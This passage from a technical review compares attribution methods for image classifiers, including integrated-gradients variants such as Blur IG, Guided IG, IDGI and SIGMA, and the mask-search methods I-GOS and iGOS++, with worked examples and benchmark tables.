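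The full map therefore looked more like the map of the flat part than the map of the rise. For Inception-v3, its similarity was 0.88 to the flat-part map and 0.63 to the rise map, where 1 means an identical pattern. Miglani and colleagues suggest leaving out the flat part, which loses 10% of the total. They then removed the top-ranked pixels in one run and the bottom-ranked pixels in another, and measured the gap between the two score curves, which is larger when the ranking is better. Leaving out the flat part raised the gap from 0.249 to 0.284, a modest improvement for such a different-looking map. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the score changes. In one of its examples, the gradient at a single point, 2% of the way along the path, gave a good map.

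The flat part still carries some information, however. In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026) revealed the pixels of one image in order of attribution and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. Ordering pixels by gradients from the flat part scored 0.69, compared with 0.92 for the steep part and 0.42 for a random order. The result comes from only one image and a path other than the straight one, but it is a reason to give the flat part less weight and not necessarily to discard it.

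The amount of speckle also depends on whether the map is computed for the raw score or the probability. Converting the raw score into a probability p multiplies its gradient by p(1 − p), leaving aside the terms for other classes. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so a flat stretch at high confidence contributes very little. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, and the speckle remains. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the score along the path before trusting a map, which takes almost no extra work and shows how much of the path is flat.

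### Changing the path: Blur IG and Guided IG

Blur IG, by Xu and colleagues, changes the image's sharpness along the path instead of its brightness. The path begins with a version of the photograph so blurred that it contains no useful information, then gradually sharpens it. The user chooses a maximum amount of blur instead of a baseline colour. Xu and colleagues chose this path because Gaussian blur, the standard kind, destroys detail without creating any. Under a few further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, it is the only filter with this property.

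The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog it accumulated when the image was nearly sharp, probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. When a network classified a container as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map.

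The average gain from Blur IG was small. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, agreement with human-drawn boxes was 0.738 for Blur IG, 0.710 for integrated gradients with a black baseline and 0.729 with an average of black and white. On retinal images, the difference between Blur IG and the black baseline was only 0.003. Blur IG doesn't need a baseline colour, but it is biased towards shape, which is a drawback if the network relies on colour.

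Guided IG, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, keeps the two ends of the path but uses the network's gradients to choose the route between them. At each step, it takes the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values. Pixels to which the network is highly sensitive are changed later. The aim is to avoid collecting large gradients that have little to do with the change in score.

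On ImageNet this raised agreement with the boxes people drew from 0.655 to 0.712 for one network, with similar gains for two others. On retina images the score fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the edge detector's 0.643. Kapishnikov and colleagues fixed this by forcing the path to meet the straight line at 20 points. The retina score rose to 0.863, above that of integrated gradients, although the ImageNet score fell slightly to 0.696.

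They also ran a test that needs no human markings. They built loops that started at a photograph, passed through two random points and returned. The score is the same at the start and end of a loop, so they argued that every pixel should get an attribution of zero. Guided IG's squared error was 19% to 28% of that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. This is good evidence that Guided IG accumulates less noise, if one accepts their definition of the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths.

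Guided IG has several drawbacks. It has to finish each step before choosing the next, so it cannot process the steps for one image in parallel. Linearity generally fails, because two networks get different paths. The partly revealed images may also look unnatural. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to make these images look more like real ones by choosing the path inside a generative model.

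Guided IG is also unstable, as the function x₁ × x₂ shows. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0), the gradient there is 0 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₁ all the way first and gives x₂ all the credit. With a baseline of (0, 0.01), it gives all the credit to x₁. Integrated gradients gives each feature about ½ in both cases.

*Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), which re-examined integrated gradients and several variants, found that Guided IG maps of the same image looked starkly different when calculated on a graphics card and on an ordinary processor. The two kinds of hardware round numbers slightly differently, which may alter the map by changing which pixels move first.

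### Pooling pixels into regions: XRAI

XRAI, an earlier method from Kapishnikov and other researchers, keeps the path unchanged and processes the attributions afterwards. It divides the photograph into segments of similar-looking pixels, combines the attributions within each segment and ranks the segments, so isolated bright pixels matter much less.

This produced a much larger gain than either change of path. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, agreement with boxes drawn by people rose from 0.729 to 0.836 on ImageNet. On retinal images it fell from 0.818 to 0.805, perhaps because small lesions do not fit neatly into segments.

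The gain partly reflects how the method works. It draws its segments from the photograph alone, without using the network. Segments tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the maps do too, which raises their score on the test. If a network reacts only to a dog's ear, XRAI may highlight the whole head. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading faithfulness for visual coherence. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found a large gain on a test without human markings, which reveals the highlighted regions and measures the network's confidence. For one network, pooling raised the score from 0.499 to 0.736. But a network can probably recognise a connected patch more easily than the same number of scattered pixels, so the higher score does not prove that the network relied on those segments.

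### Counting only part of each step: IDGI

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep whatever path the user has chosen and change how much each step contributes. In an ordinary step, entry i gets its gradient gᵢ multiplied by the amount it changed. In IDGI it gets

d × gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²,

where d is the change in the score over the step. The shares always add up to d. If the score does not change, d is 0 and the step contributes nothing. In the example with gradients of 5 and −5, both pixels now get zero instead of 0.05 and −0.05, so IDGI deals directly with the speckle from flat stretches.

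Yang and colleagues reason that only movement in the direction of the gradient changes the score, and the rest of each step is noise. They acknowledge that IDGI gives up linearity but consider this unimportant in practice. Two other consequences of the formula seem more serious.

First, IDGI squares the gradients, which removes their signs. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, correctly showing that x₂ lowers the score. IDGI gives ½ to each, as if both had raised it, which could badly mislead someone looking for evidence against a diagnosis.

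Second, the formula no longer contains xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels can get credit with a black baseline, which solves the problem of the missing whale. But a feature can also get credit for a change in the output that it did not contribute to. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0), with baseline (0, 0), IDGI gives ½ to x₂ although x₂ stays at 0.

Yang and colleagues report large improvements across 11 classifiers when they add IDGI to integrated gradients, Blur IG and Guided IG. Singhi and Kumari repeated the tests on ten of these classifiers, with more than 33,000 images for each, and mostly got the same results. They had to write much of the code themselves because the published code was incomplete. They also noticed that IDGI maps were patchier and followed the edges in the photograph less closely.

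The main new finding is that IDGI is more sensitive to the number of steps than the methods it modifies. It assumes that the score changes in a straight line within each step, which is a poor approximation when the steps are large. The completeness check does not reveal this error, because IDGI forces the attributions in each step to sum exactly to the score change, so the gap is zero even with a single step. The only safeguard is to repeat the calculation with more steps.

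### Doing without a fixed baseline: SIGMA

SIGMA, the method of Henry and colleagues, starts at the photograph and searches for a path along which the network loses confidence. The program adds a random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and runs the network on both. It uses the difference in confidence to decide which way to change the image, and takes a small step that way. It then computes the gradient at the new image and rescales it so that its values add up to the drop in confidence. It repeats these steps until confidence falls below 1%, then adds up the rescaled gradients. Because the path is random, Henry and colleagues averaged seven paths for each map.

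One comparison tested SIGMA against integrated gradients, Guided IG and *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), which uses an image from another class as a reference. It measured how quickly the model's confidence returned as the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs were revealed.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | IG2 | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
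| InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |

SIGMA came first on three of the four networks, though sometimes only by 0.01. Its agreement with experts was mixed. On X-ray scans of baggage, SIGMA's brightest point fell on the prohibited item 58% of the time, compared with 23% for integrated gradients. On lung scans, the brightest point fell on the marked nodule 94% of the time for integrated gradients and only 58% for SIGMA.

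SIGMA removes the choice of a baseline, but it still compares the photograph with another image, the one its search ends on. A person still sees a goldfish in these final images, while the network classifies them as a tiger shark, a hammerhead or a turtle. Henry and colleagues liken them to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. The map therefore shows which pixels the network was sensitive to as noise destroyed its confidence. That is reasonable to want to know, but it is different from what evidence for a goldfish the photograph contains.

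The rescaling is another weak point. It divides by the sum of all the gradients, which can be close to zero when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. Dividing by such a small sum would inflate the attributions from that step. As with IDGI, the rescaling also guarantees the correct total, so completeness is not evidence that the individual values are right.

### How the variants compare

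Most of these results come from the methods' inventors. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), a more independent comparison, tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, sampling at most 5,000 images from each. The table shows its ImageNet scores for deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better).

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, vision transformer | Insertion, vision transformer |
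|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.055 | 0.320 | 0.143 | 0.404 |
| Blur IG | 0.049 | 0.259 | 0.100 | 0.349 |
| Guided IG | 0.038 | 0.279 | 0.068 | 0.390 |
| IDGI | 0.063 | 0.377 | 0.111 | 0.406 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.058 | 0.501 | 0.150 | 0.493 |

On both networks, Blur IG and Guided IG scored better than integrated gradients on deletion but worse on insertion. IDGI scored better on insertion and worse on deletion with ResNet-50. With the transformer it improved both scores, though insertion hardly changed. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages maps over noisy copies of the image, improved insertion the most but did slightly worse on deletion.

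The results on medical images are no clearer. On ResNet-50, IDGI had the best average rank of all 11 methods for blood cells but came ninth for slides of colon tissue, where the plain gradient came first. Guided IG was first on one set of organ scans and last on scans of the retina's layers. These ranks are rough because two of the six measures behind them have identical values, so the same result is counted twice. The benchmark also used only 50 steps, so some of its maps were probably inaccurate, judging by Swain and Singhi's measurements. Even so, none of the variants looks like a safe general replacement for integrated gradients. Someone choosing between them would do better to test them on their own network and images.

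### Baselines for text and pictures together

Models that take both text and images need a baseline for each. Text has no equivalent of a black image, and there is no word halfway between two words. The usual solution is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words). A path can run smoothly between two embeddings even though the points in between don't correspond to any text.

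Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used such a baseline to study how pictures affect a model's judgement of words. They asked Qwen2.5-VL to rate how concrete a word is from 1 to 5 while showing it a picture it did not need for the task. For the baseline, they replaced the user's text with padding (meaningless filler tokens) and the picture with a black image. They kept the template, the fixed tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Without it, the baseline would also differ from the input in format, and some of the credit would go to the formatting rather than to the user's text and picture.

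Jiang and colleagues used the example of the word "nature", which people rate at 2.92 on average. They added up the absolute values of the attributions and calculated the picture's share of the total.

| Picture shown | Picture's share of attribution | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 3 |
| Photograph from ImageNet | 7.8% | 5 |
| Photograph from Wikimedia | 9.9% | 5 |

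The picture's share rose with the error, which fits the idea that the photographs distracted the model. The white picture got almost no share, although white is as far from the black baseline as possible, so the share does not simply measure how bright the picture is.

Still, this is one word, and the map divides up the score of whichever answer the model gave, which was "3" in the first two rows and "5" in the last two. The calculation used only eight steps, far fewer than other language models have needed. The choice of baseline also matters, because a black photograph would get a share of zero by definition, even if it had changed the model's answer.

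## I-GOS: finding a mask with integrated gradients

Mask methods directly test what happens when part of an image is removed, which attributions do not predict. They search for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score. I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) uses averaged gradients to make this search faster and less likely to stop at a poor solution.

### What the search minimises

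Fong and Vedaldi turned the search into an optimisation problem in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Write h(M) for the class score of the blended image M × I + (1 − M) × B, in which the mask M keeps parts of the photograph I and replaces the rest with the baseline B. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the program looks for the mask that minimises

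F(M) = h(M) + λ₁ × Σᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + λ₂ × TV(M).

The score term h(M) is low when the mask hides whatever the network needs to recognise the class. Minimising this term alone can produce a useless mask that hides the whole photograph.

The area term, Σ(1 − Mᵢ), prevents this by adding a penalty for every hidden cell of the mask. With λ₁ = 0.001, for example, hiding one more cell improves the objective only if it lowers the score by more than 0.001, ignoring smoothness.

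The last term, total variation, penalizes roughness. It raises the difference between neighbouring mask values to a power and adds up the results. Fong and Vedaldi used the third power, which penalizes gradual edges much less than sharp ones. Going from 0 to 1 in a single jump adds 1³ = 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01.

The user chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the choice affects the map. A heavy area penalty gives a small mask that may miss part of the evidence, and a light one lets the mask spread. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this balancing by fixing the area in advance and searching for the best mask of that size.

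One advantage of a mask is that anyone can check it by editing the picture. For a photograph that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce. They then hid each object by hand, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They attributed this to the training pictures for this class containing more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. In a photograph of a truck, a version of Excitation Backprop had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the network could identify the truck without it.

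### Why ordinary gradient descent struggles

The obvious way to minimise F is gradient descent, which computes how F changes with each mask value, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers F, and repeats. This is slow because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current mask. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps per image, and Qi and colleagues allowed their own version of the method up to 500.

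Gradient descent can also stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a very different mask would be much better. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and baseline 0, shows how this happens. There is only one feature, so the mask is a single number m, and the blended input is 2m. The score is 2m while m is below ½ and stays at 1 above that. With an area weight of 0.1 and no smoothness term,

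F(m) = min(2m, 1) + 0.1 × (1 − m).

At m = 1, nothing is hidden and F = 1. Lowering m slightly leaves the score unchanged but adds an area penalty, so F rises and gradient descent stays at m = 1. But hiding the feature completely by setting m = 0 would reduce F to 0.1.

Fong and Vedaldi reduce the risk of this trap by starting from a circle in the middle of the image, just large enough to remove 99% of the score that full blurring would remove. Other traps remain because a deep network's score is a very irregular function of the mask. Qi and colleagues give examples in which the older method's mask for "yawl", a kind of sailing boat, settled on a person, and its mask for "impala" settled on the grass. They attribute both to bad local optima. The masks' locations alone don't prove this, because a network may well use grass to recognise an antelope. Finding another mask with a lower F would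 be better evidence of a bad local optimum.

### The algorithm, step by step

I-GOS keeps the objective and changes how the program searches for the minimum.

1. Set every mask value to 1, so that nothing is hidden. The mask can be coarser than the photograph, for example 28 by 28 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In that case the program enlarges it smoothly before blending.
2. Make S scaled copies of the mask, (1/S)M, (2/S)M and so on up to M itself. S is usually 20. The corresponding blended images run from nearly pure baseline to the current masked photograph.
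3. Add different random noise to the photograph for each copy.
4. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the mask for each copy, and average the results.
5. Add the ordinary gradients of the area and smoothness penalties. Call the sum T.
6. Choose a step size α by the line search described below.
7. Replace M with M − αT and clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
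8. Repeat from step 2 until the mask settles or the program reaches its limit of iterations.

Without the noise, the average in step 4 is

D(M) = (1/S) × Σₛ ∂h((s/S)M)/∂M, for s = 1, …, S.

Each average needs 20 gradient computations, so it makes sense to get as much as possible out of each one. A line search does this by trying a large step first. It accepts the step size α if

F(M − αT) − F(M) ≤ −α × β × ‖T‖²,

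where ‖T‖² is the sum of the squared entries of T and β is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. In words, F must fall by at least a small amount that grows with the step. If it does not, the program shrinks α by a fixed factor and tries again. These trials only require running the network forwards, which is cheaper than computing gradients.

This is a revised version of the Armijo condition, a standard test in optimisation. The standard version uses the true gradient of F at the current mask in place of one of the two factors of T in the formula above. But T contains an average of gradients from other masks, so it may point in a direction in which F at first rises, and the standard test could then accept a step that raises F. Qi and colleagues therefore use T for both factors, so an accepted step always lowers F.

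Using T instead of the true gradient loses the guarantee that some sufficiently small step will pass the standard test, so it's possible that no step may pass. If none has passed when α reaches its lower limit, the program takes that smallest step anyway, even if F rises.

In the one-feature example, with S = 5 and m = 1, the scaled masks give inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The score has slopes of 0.4 and 0.8 with respect to m at the two lowest inputs and is flat at the other three, so the average slope is 0.24. Adding the area penalty's contribution of −0.1 gives T = 0.14, which now pushes the search toward a lower m.

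A step of size 1 would fail the test because it gives m = 0.86 and F = 1.014, slightly above the starting value of 1. A step of size 5 gives m = 0.3 and F = 0.67, and passes. At m = 0.3 all five slopes count, T rises to 1.1, and another step of size 5 takes m below zero. Clipping sets it to 0, where F has its minimum of 0.1. The search needs the large first step to cross the flat stretch. Qi and colleagues likewise recommend a high upper limit for α and a small β.

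### A search direction, not an attribution

I-GOS outputs a mask, but at full resolution the average gradient on its first iteration is almost an integrated gradients map with a blurred baseline. Every mask value starts at 1, so the blended images lie on the straight path from the blurred baseline to the photograph. The gradient for each mask value already includes the difference between the pixel and its baseline as a factor, because the pixel changes by that amount as the mask value goes from 0 to 1. Apart from the noise, the average differs from integrated gradients only in giving more weight to images near the photograph, because scaling the mask by s/S also scales its gradient by s/S.

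After the first step, the two methods differ. I-GOS computes a new average for each new mask, combines it with the penalties, and uses the result only to decide how to change the mask next. The final map is the mask itself, and its lowest values mark the most important places.

Completeness therefore does not apply to an I-GOS map. The mask values do not add up to the score, and a pixel's value is not its share of the score. The map also has no negative values. Hiding a pixel that lowers the class score would raise the score, so the search tends to leave that pixel visible, as it does a pixel that has no effect. An integrated gradients map can distinguish these two cases.

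Like integrated gradients, the search tends to miss pixels that match the baseline, which here are those in smooth areas. The mask may still include them along with their surroundings, either because it is coarse or because of the smoothness penalty.

### Why moving towards the baseline may help

Unlike in most optimisation problems, the location of the minimum is roughly known here for one part of F, h(M). The user picks a baseline with almost no score for the class, so the mask that hides everything nearly minimises h(M). The area penalty for that mask is far too high for it to be an acceptable answer, but it provides a direction for the search.

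Qi and colleagues speculate about why I-GOS may find better masks than ordinary gradient descent. They picture the masks with acceptable area and smoothness as a region on a plane. The search starts inside this region, and the baseline lies outside it. Ordinary gradient descent follows the local slope and may stop at a nearby local minimum. A search that keeps heading toward the baseline may pass that minimum and reach a better mask before the penalties stop it.

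The formula for D(M) supports a more exact reading. Since each term is the gradient of the score for one scaled mask, their average is the gradient of the average score. Leaving aside the noise, T points uphill on the function

(1/S) × Σₛ h((s/S)M) + λ₁ × Σᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + λ₂ × TV(M).

Li similarly describes I-GOS as lowering the score for the masked photograph and, at the same time, for versions of it mixed with the baseline. By this measure, a good mask has to lower the score at many strengths, so a dip in the score at one particular mask has less influence. However, the line search still tests F, which contains the score of the unscaled mask only, so the algorithm takes its direction from one function and checks its progress on another.

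The averaging makes no real difference when the score is a quadratic function with its minimum exactly at the baseline. The gradient then grows in proportion to the distance from the baseline, so all the gradients along the path point in the same direction. Qi and colleagues prove that their average is the ordinary gradient multiplied by (S + 1)/(2S), or 0.525 for S = 20. Their proof leaves out the factor s/S that comes from scaling the mask. Including it changes the multiplier to about 0.36, but I-GOS still moves in the same direction as gradient descent. The averaging matters only where the score has a more complicated shape.

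Qi and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges for deep networks, which are more complicated. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

Their best evidence for the search itself is a comparison of the final values of F. They ran I-GOS and the older mask method on the classifier VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks and three pairs of penalty weights.

| Area weight λ₁ | Smoothness weight λ₂ | Final F, I-GOS | Final F, older method |
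|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.335 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.374 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.610 | 0.679 |

Only values in the same row are comparable, since heavier penalties raise F for any given mask. I-GOS reached a lower value in every row, so it found better solutions to the same problem. But the two programs also differ in their line search and their use of noise, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from averaging gradients.

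Local optima remain a problem for I-GOS on very coarse masks. On a grid of 7 by 7 patches, Li's group used beam search, which builds up combinations of patches and keeps the most promising ones at each stage. Beam search found small regions that were enough for a confident prediction considerably more often than I-GOS did. The comparison somewhat favours beam search, because it looked for regions that preserve the prediction, while I-GOS looks for regions whose removal destroys it. Still, Li attributes the difference to the irregular shape of the objective, a problem I-GOS was meant to ease. Beam search is practical here only because the grid has 49 patches, whereas a mask of 224 by 224 has 50,176 values.

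### Adversarial masks

A mask can lower the score without covering the evidence, because small changes to an image can fool a network. Adversarial attacks do this on purpose, and a program that searches for a mask to lower the score can easily find such a change by accident.

In one example, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask for a photograph of a cup, using blur, noise and a constant colour together. The mask drew intricate swirls along the rim instead of covering the cup, and the network no longer recognised the cup. In another photograph, the object to remove was a pole. With a constant colour, the mask left the pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky.

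These masks show that swirls can disrupt the network's predictions, but not what the network relied on in the original photograph, which is what a saliency map is meant to show. Someone who trusted the second mask would conclude that the network recognises poles by the sky.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Qi and colleagues show a photograph of a daddy longlegs for which one version of I-GOS hid only parts of each leg. They suggest that breaking up the legs may have been enough to lower the network's confidence. The mask is in roughly the right place, but it marks the parts of the image that are easiest to damage and misses most of the evidence.

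The insertion score helps to expose adversarial masks. If the marked pixels contain the evidence, showing only those pixels on a blurred background should restore the class's probability, which a few pieces of leg will not do. The deletion score doesn't help, because adversarial masks are good at lowering the class score.

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found a similar difficulty with a different approach. They trained a second network to produce masks for a classifier. When they kept the classifier fixed and rewarded only masks that damaged its predictions, the masks located objects very poorly, though locating objects tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Their best masks came from also rewarding the network for keeping enough of the image to classify it. *iGOS++*, the successor to I-GOS,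 uses the same idea.

### What the defences contribute

I-GOS has four main defences against adversarial masks, three of them adapted from Fong and Vedaldi.

A black or grey patch creates a sharp outline where it meets the photograph, and the network may treat that outline as a feature. A blurred baseline avoids this, but the blur has to be strong enough that the network no longer recognizes the class. Li's group found that the blur in some earlier research left the network with some confidence in the class, so they checked that its confidence on their baseline was close to zero.

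Each of the 20 copies contains different noise, so a pattern that fools the network only in combination with particular pixel values is unlikely to work on all of them. For a similar reason, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the photograph at random by up to a few pixels instead of adding noise.

The smoothness penalty discourages fine patterns such as swirls. A low-resolution mask cannot represent them at all because it has too few values. A 28 by 28 mask has 784 values, each controlling a block of about 8 by 8 pixels.

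Qi and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them one at a time and computing deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better) on VGG19.

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| Without total variation | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
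| Without noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |
| With a fixed step size | 0.0393 | 0.5024 | 0.0906 | 0.5403 |

At the higher resolution, removing the smoothness penalty slightly improves the deletion score but lowers the insertion score from 0.5246 to 0.3712. The masks become better at breaking the prediction but much worse at marking enough evidence to restore it, as one would expect from adversarial masks. Comparing deletion scores alone would therefore lead to choosing the wrong version.

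Removing the noise lowers the insertion score substantially for a 224 by 224 mask, to 0.4194, but has little effect at 28 by 28. Qi and colleagues explain that a coarse mask is already protected. In the daddy longlegs example, adding noise made the map show the legs in full.

The table has no row for the most interesting change, replacing the averaged gradients with ordinary ones and keeping everything else the same. Comparisons with the older mask method on the same network give a hint, though. At 224 by 224, the older method had an insertion score of 0.4158 and a deletion score of 0.0482, and I-GOS without noise is barely better on insertion and worse on deletion. At 28 by 28, the older method's insertion score was 0.5335, and I-GOS with a fixed step size reaches only 0.5403. Much of the advantage in these scores seems to depend on the noise at high resolution and on the line search at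 low resolution. The parts may depend on one another, so this does not prove that averaging gradients contributes little. But the experiments do not show that averaging is the main reason for the improvement, even though the method's name suggests it is.

It is also unclear whether smoothness makes masks more faithful or only more attractive. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that work by removing features, calls Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation tricks key to making the explanations visually compelling. The insertion scores suggest that smoothness does more than improve a mask's appearance, since no person judges them. However, the scores are probably biased towards connected patches, as they may have been with XRAI.

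Fong and Vedaldi also checked their finished masks by blurring them, turning them into on-or-off shapes and applying them to 5,000 photographs using a constant colour, noise or blur. The class scores fell quickly in all three cases, although the masks had been optimised only for blur. A mask that relied on fine detail would probably have stopped working, so most of their masks seem to have marked regions that mattered.

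The defences make small or thin features harder to capture. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to produce clear maps for very small objects, and they blamed the area and smoothness penalties. A coarse mask has similar difficulty with thin parts such as an insect's legs. Qi and colleagues find 28 by 28 maps more pleasant to look at, but they sometimes use 224 by 224 maps to capture these parts, even though adversarial masks are most common at that resolution.

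### How long it takes

Qi and colleagues timed the methods on ResNet50 with a single graphics card, averaging over 5,000 images.

| Method | Seconds per image, 224 × 224 map |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | under 1 |
| I-GOS | 6.07 |
| Older mask method | 17.03 |
| RISE | 61.77 |

A coarser mask saves little time. With a 7 by 7 mask, I-GOS still took 5.62 seconds, because the program has to run the whole network no matter how few values the mask has.

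I-GOS needed 13 iterations on average. At 20 gradients per iteration, that is about 260 gradient computations, compared with up to 500 for the older method, so I-GOS reduces computation by less than it reduces iterations. Current hardware would shorten all of these times, but I-GOS would still be much slower than integrated gradients, which may need only 20 gradients for a rough map. At six seconds per image, I-GOS is fast enough for someone studying a single scan, but 100,000 images would take about a week on one such card.

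### Where it fails

Qi and colleagues report that I-GOS and similar methods usually work badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. In the failure they show, the mask was adversarial, and the class's probability did not recover until almost every pixel was restored.

Low confidence is the easier case to understand. The search works by lowering the score, which has little room to fall if it is already close to the baseline's. The penalties or chance irregularities in the network can then determine the result. The same problem appeared when Qi and colleagues ran the pointing game, because the network gave some of the labelled objects very small scores. This greatly affected both I-GOS and the older mask method, but RISE, which does not optimise anything, seemed unaffected.

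Wrong predictions are a more serious limitation, because they are often the reason for making a map. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a network labelled a black sheep "cow". Maps of the evidence for "cow" and for "sheep" would both be useful. If the network gave "sheep" almost no probability, both warnings apply to the "sheep" map. The "cow" map may also be unreliable, even if the network was very confident in that label.

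XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, the developers' description of the software, repeats both warnings and links them to the use of gradients along the path to the baseline. It also recommends the successor method, *iGOS++*, for debugging models and finding errors in data. This recommendation is compatible with the warnings, since a map of a correct prediction can also reveal a fault, as the spoon in the chocolate sauce picture did. But an engineer who starts from a list of the network's mistakes is using the method on the kind of images where its developers trust it least. Qi and colleagues do not report how often it fails on them.

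The engineer can test each map by showing the network only the marked region on a blurred background. If the probability of "cow" rises again, the region contains enough evidence to cause the mistake. If it doesn't, the search may have missed the evidence, or the evidence may have been spread across the image, and the engineer can't tell which from the mask alone. Qi and colleagues found a possible case of spread-out evidence when they made maps for photographs that they had altered with faint noise to fool the network. They had to restore almost the entire altered image before the network gave the false answer again, perhaps because the noise covered the whole picture and there was no small region to find.

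## iGOS++ and later mask methods

iGOS++, the successor to I-GOS, searches for a region that destroys the network's prediction when hidden and restores it when shown alone. With I-GOS, researchers can check whether the marked region alone restores the prediction after the search has finished. iGOS++ makes this check part of the search.

### Why deletion alone finds fragments

Suppose a network recognises an object only when two of the object's parts are both visible, so the score is 1 with both parts and 0 otherwise. Hiding either part lowers the score to 0, but showing either part alone also gives 0.

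A mask can mark neither part, one part or both, and each marked part adds an area penalty λ between 0 and 1. The deletion loss is the score that remains when the marked parts are hidden, plus the total penalty. The combined loss also subtracts the score the marked parts produce on their own, which is the insertion objective.

| Marked parts | Score with them hidden | Score with only them shown | Deletion cost | Combined cost |
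|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 0 | λ | λ |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 2λ | 2λ − 1 |

With deletion alone, the best mask marks only one part, because the score is then already 0 and marking the second part would just add λ to the cost. With the combined cost, the best mask marks both parts whenever λ is below 1, because 2λ − 1 is then smaller than λ. If λ is 0.2, for example, the combined cost is 1 for marking neither part, 0.2 for marking one and −0.6 for marking both.

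Minimizing the insertion objective alone would also find both parts, but only if λ is below ½. Above that, the objective's value with both parts selected, 2λ − 1, is positive, so an empty mask gives a lower value, 0.

However, the combined cost doesn't distinguish whether the network needs both parts or only one. Suppose that either part is enough, as when a photograph contains two sheep. Hiding one part leaves the score at 1, and showing only one part also gives 1. The combined cost is therefore 1 − 1 + λ for marking one part and 0 − 1 + 2λ for marking both. Both costs are the same as before, so the best mask again covers both parts.

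Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, show the fragment problem in a photograph of a tiger beetle, which has long, thin legs. The I-GOS mask marked scattered points that broke up the legs, and the network had very low confidence when it received only those points. When it received the same number of pixels from an iGOS++ mask, 6% of the image, its confidence was 99.2%.

### The iGOS++ objective

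As in I-GOS, h(M) is the class score of the photograph after it is blended using the mask M. The reversed mask 1 − M shows only what M hides. The simplest way to combine the two objectives would be to minimise h(M) − h(1 − M) plus the penalties.

iGOS++ instead optimises two masks, X for deletion and Y for insertion, along with their cell-by-cell product P = X × Y. It minimises

h(X) − h(1 − Y) + h(P) − h(1 − P) + λ₁ × Σᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) + λ₂ × BTV(P).

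The first term is low when hiding the region marked by X removes the prediction. The second is low when the region marked by Y is enough to produce the prediction. The next two terms apply the same two tests to the product of the masks, P, which is the final map. A value near 0 marks a cell, and P is near 0 wherever X or Y is, so it marks every cell that either mask does. The area and smoothness penalties apply only to P, which penalizes X and Y for marking different places.

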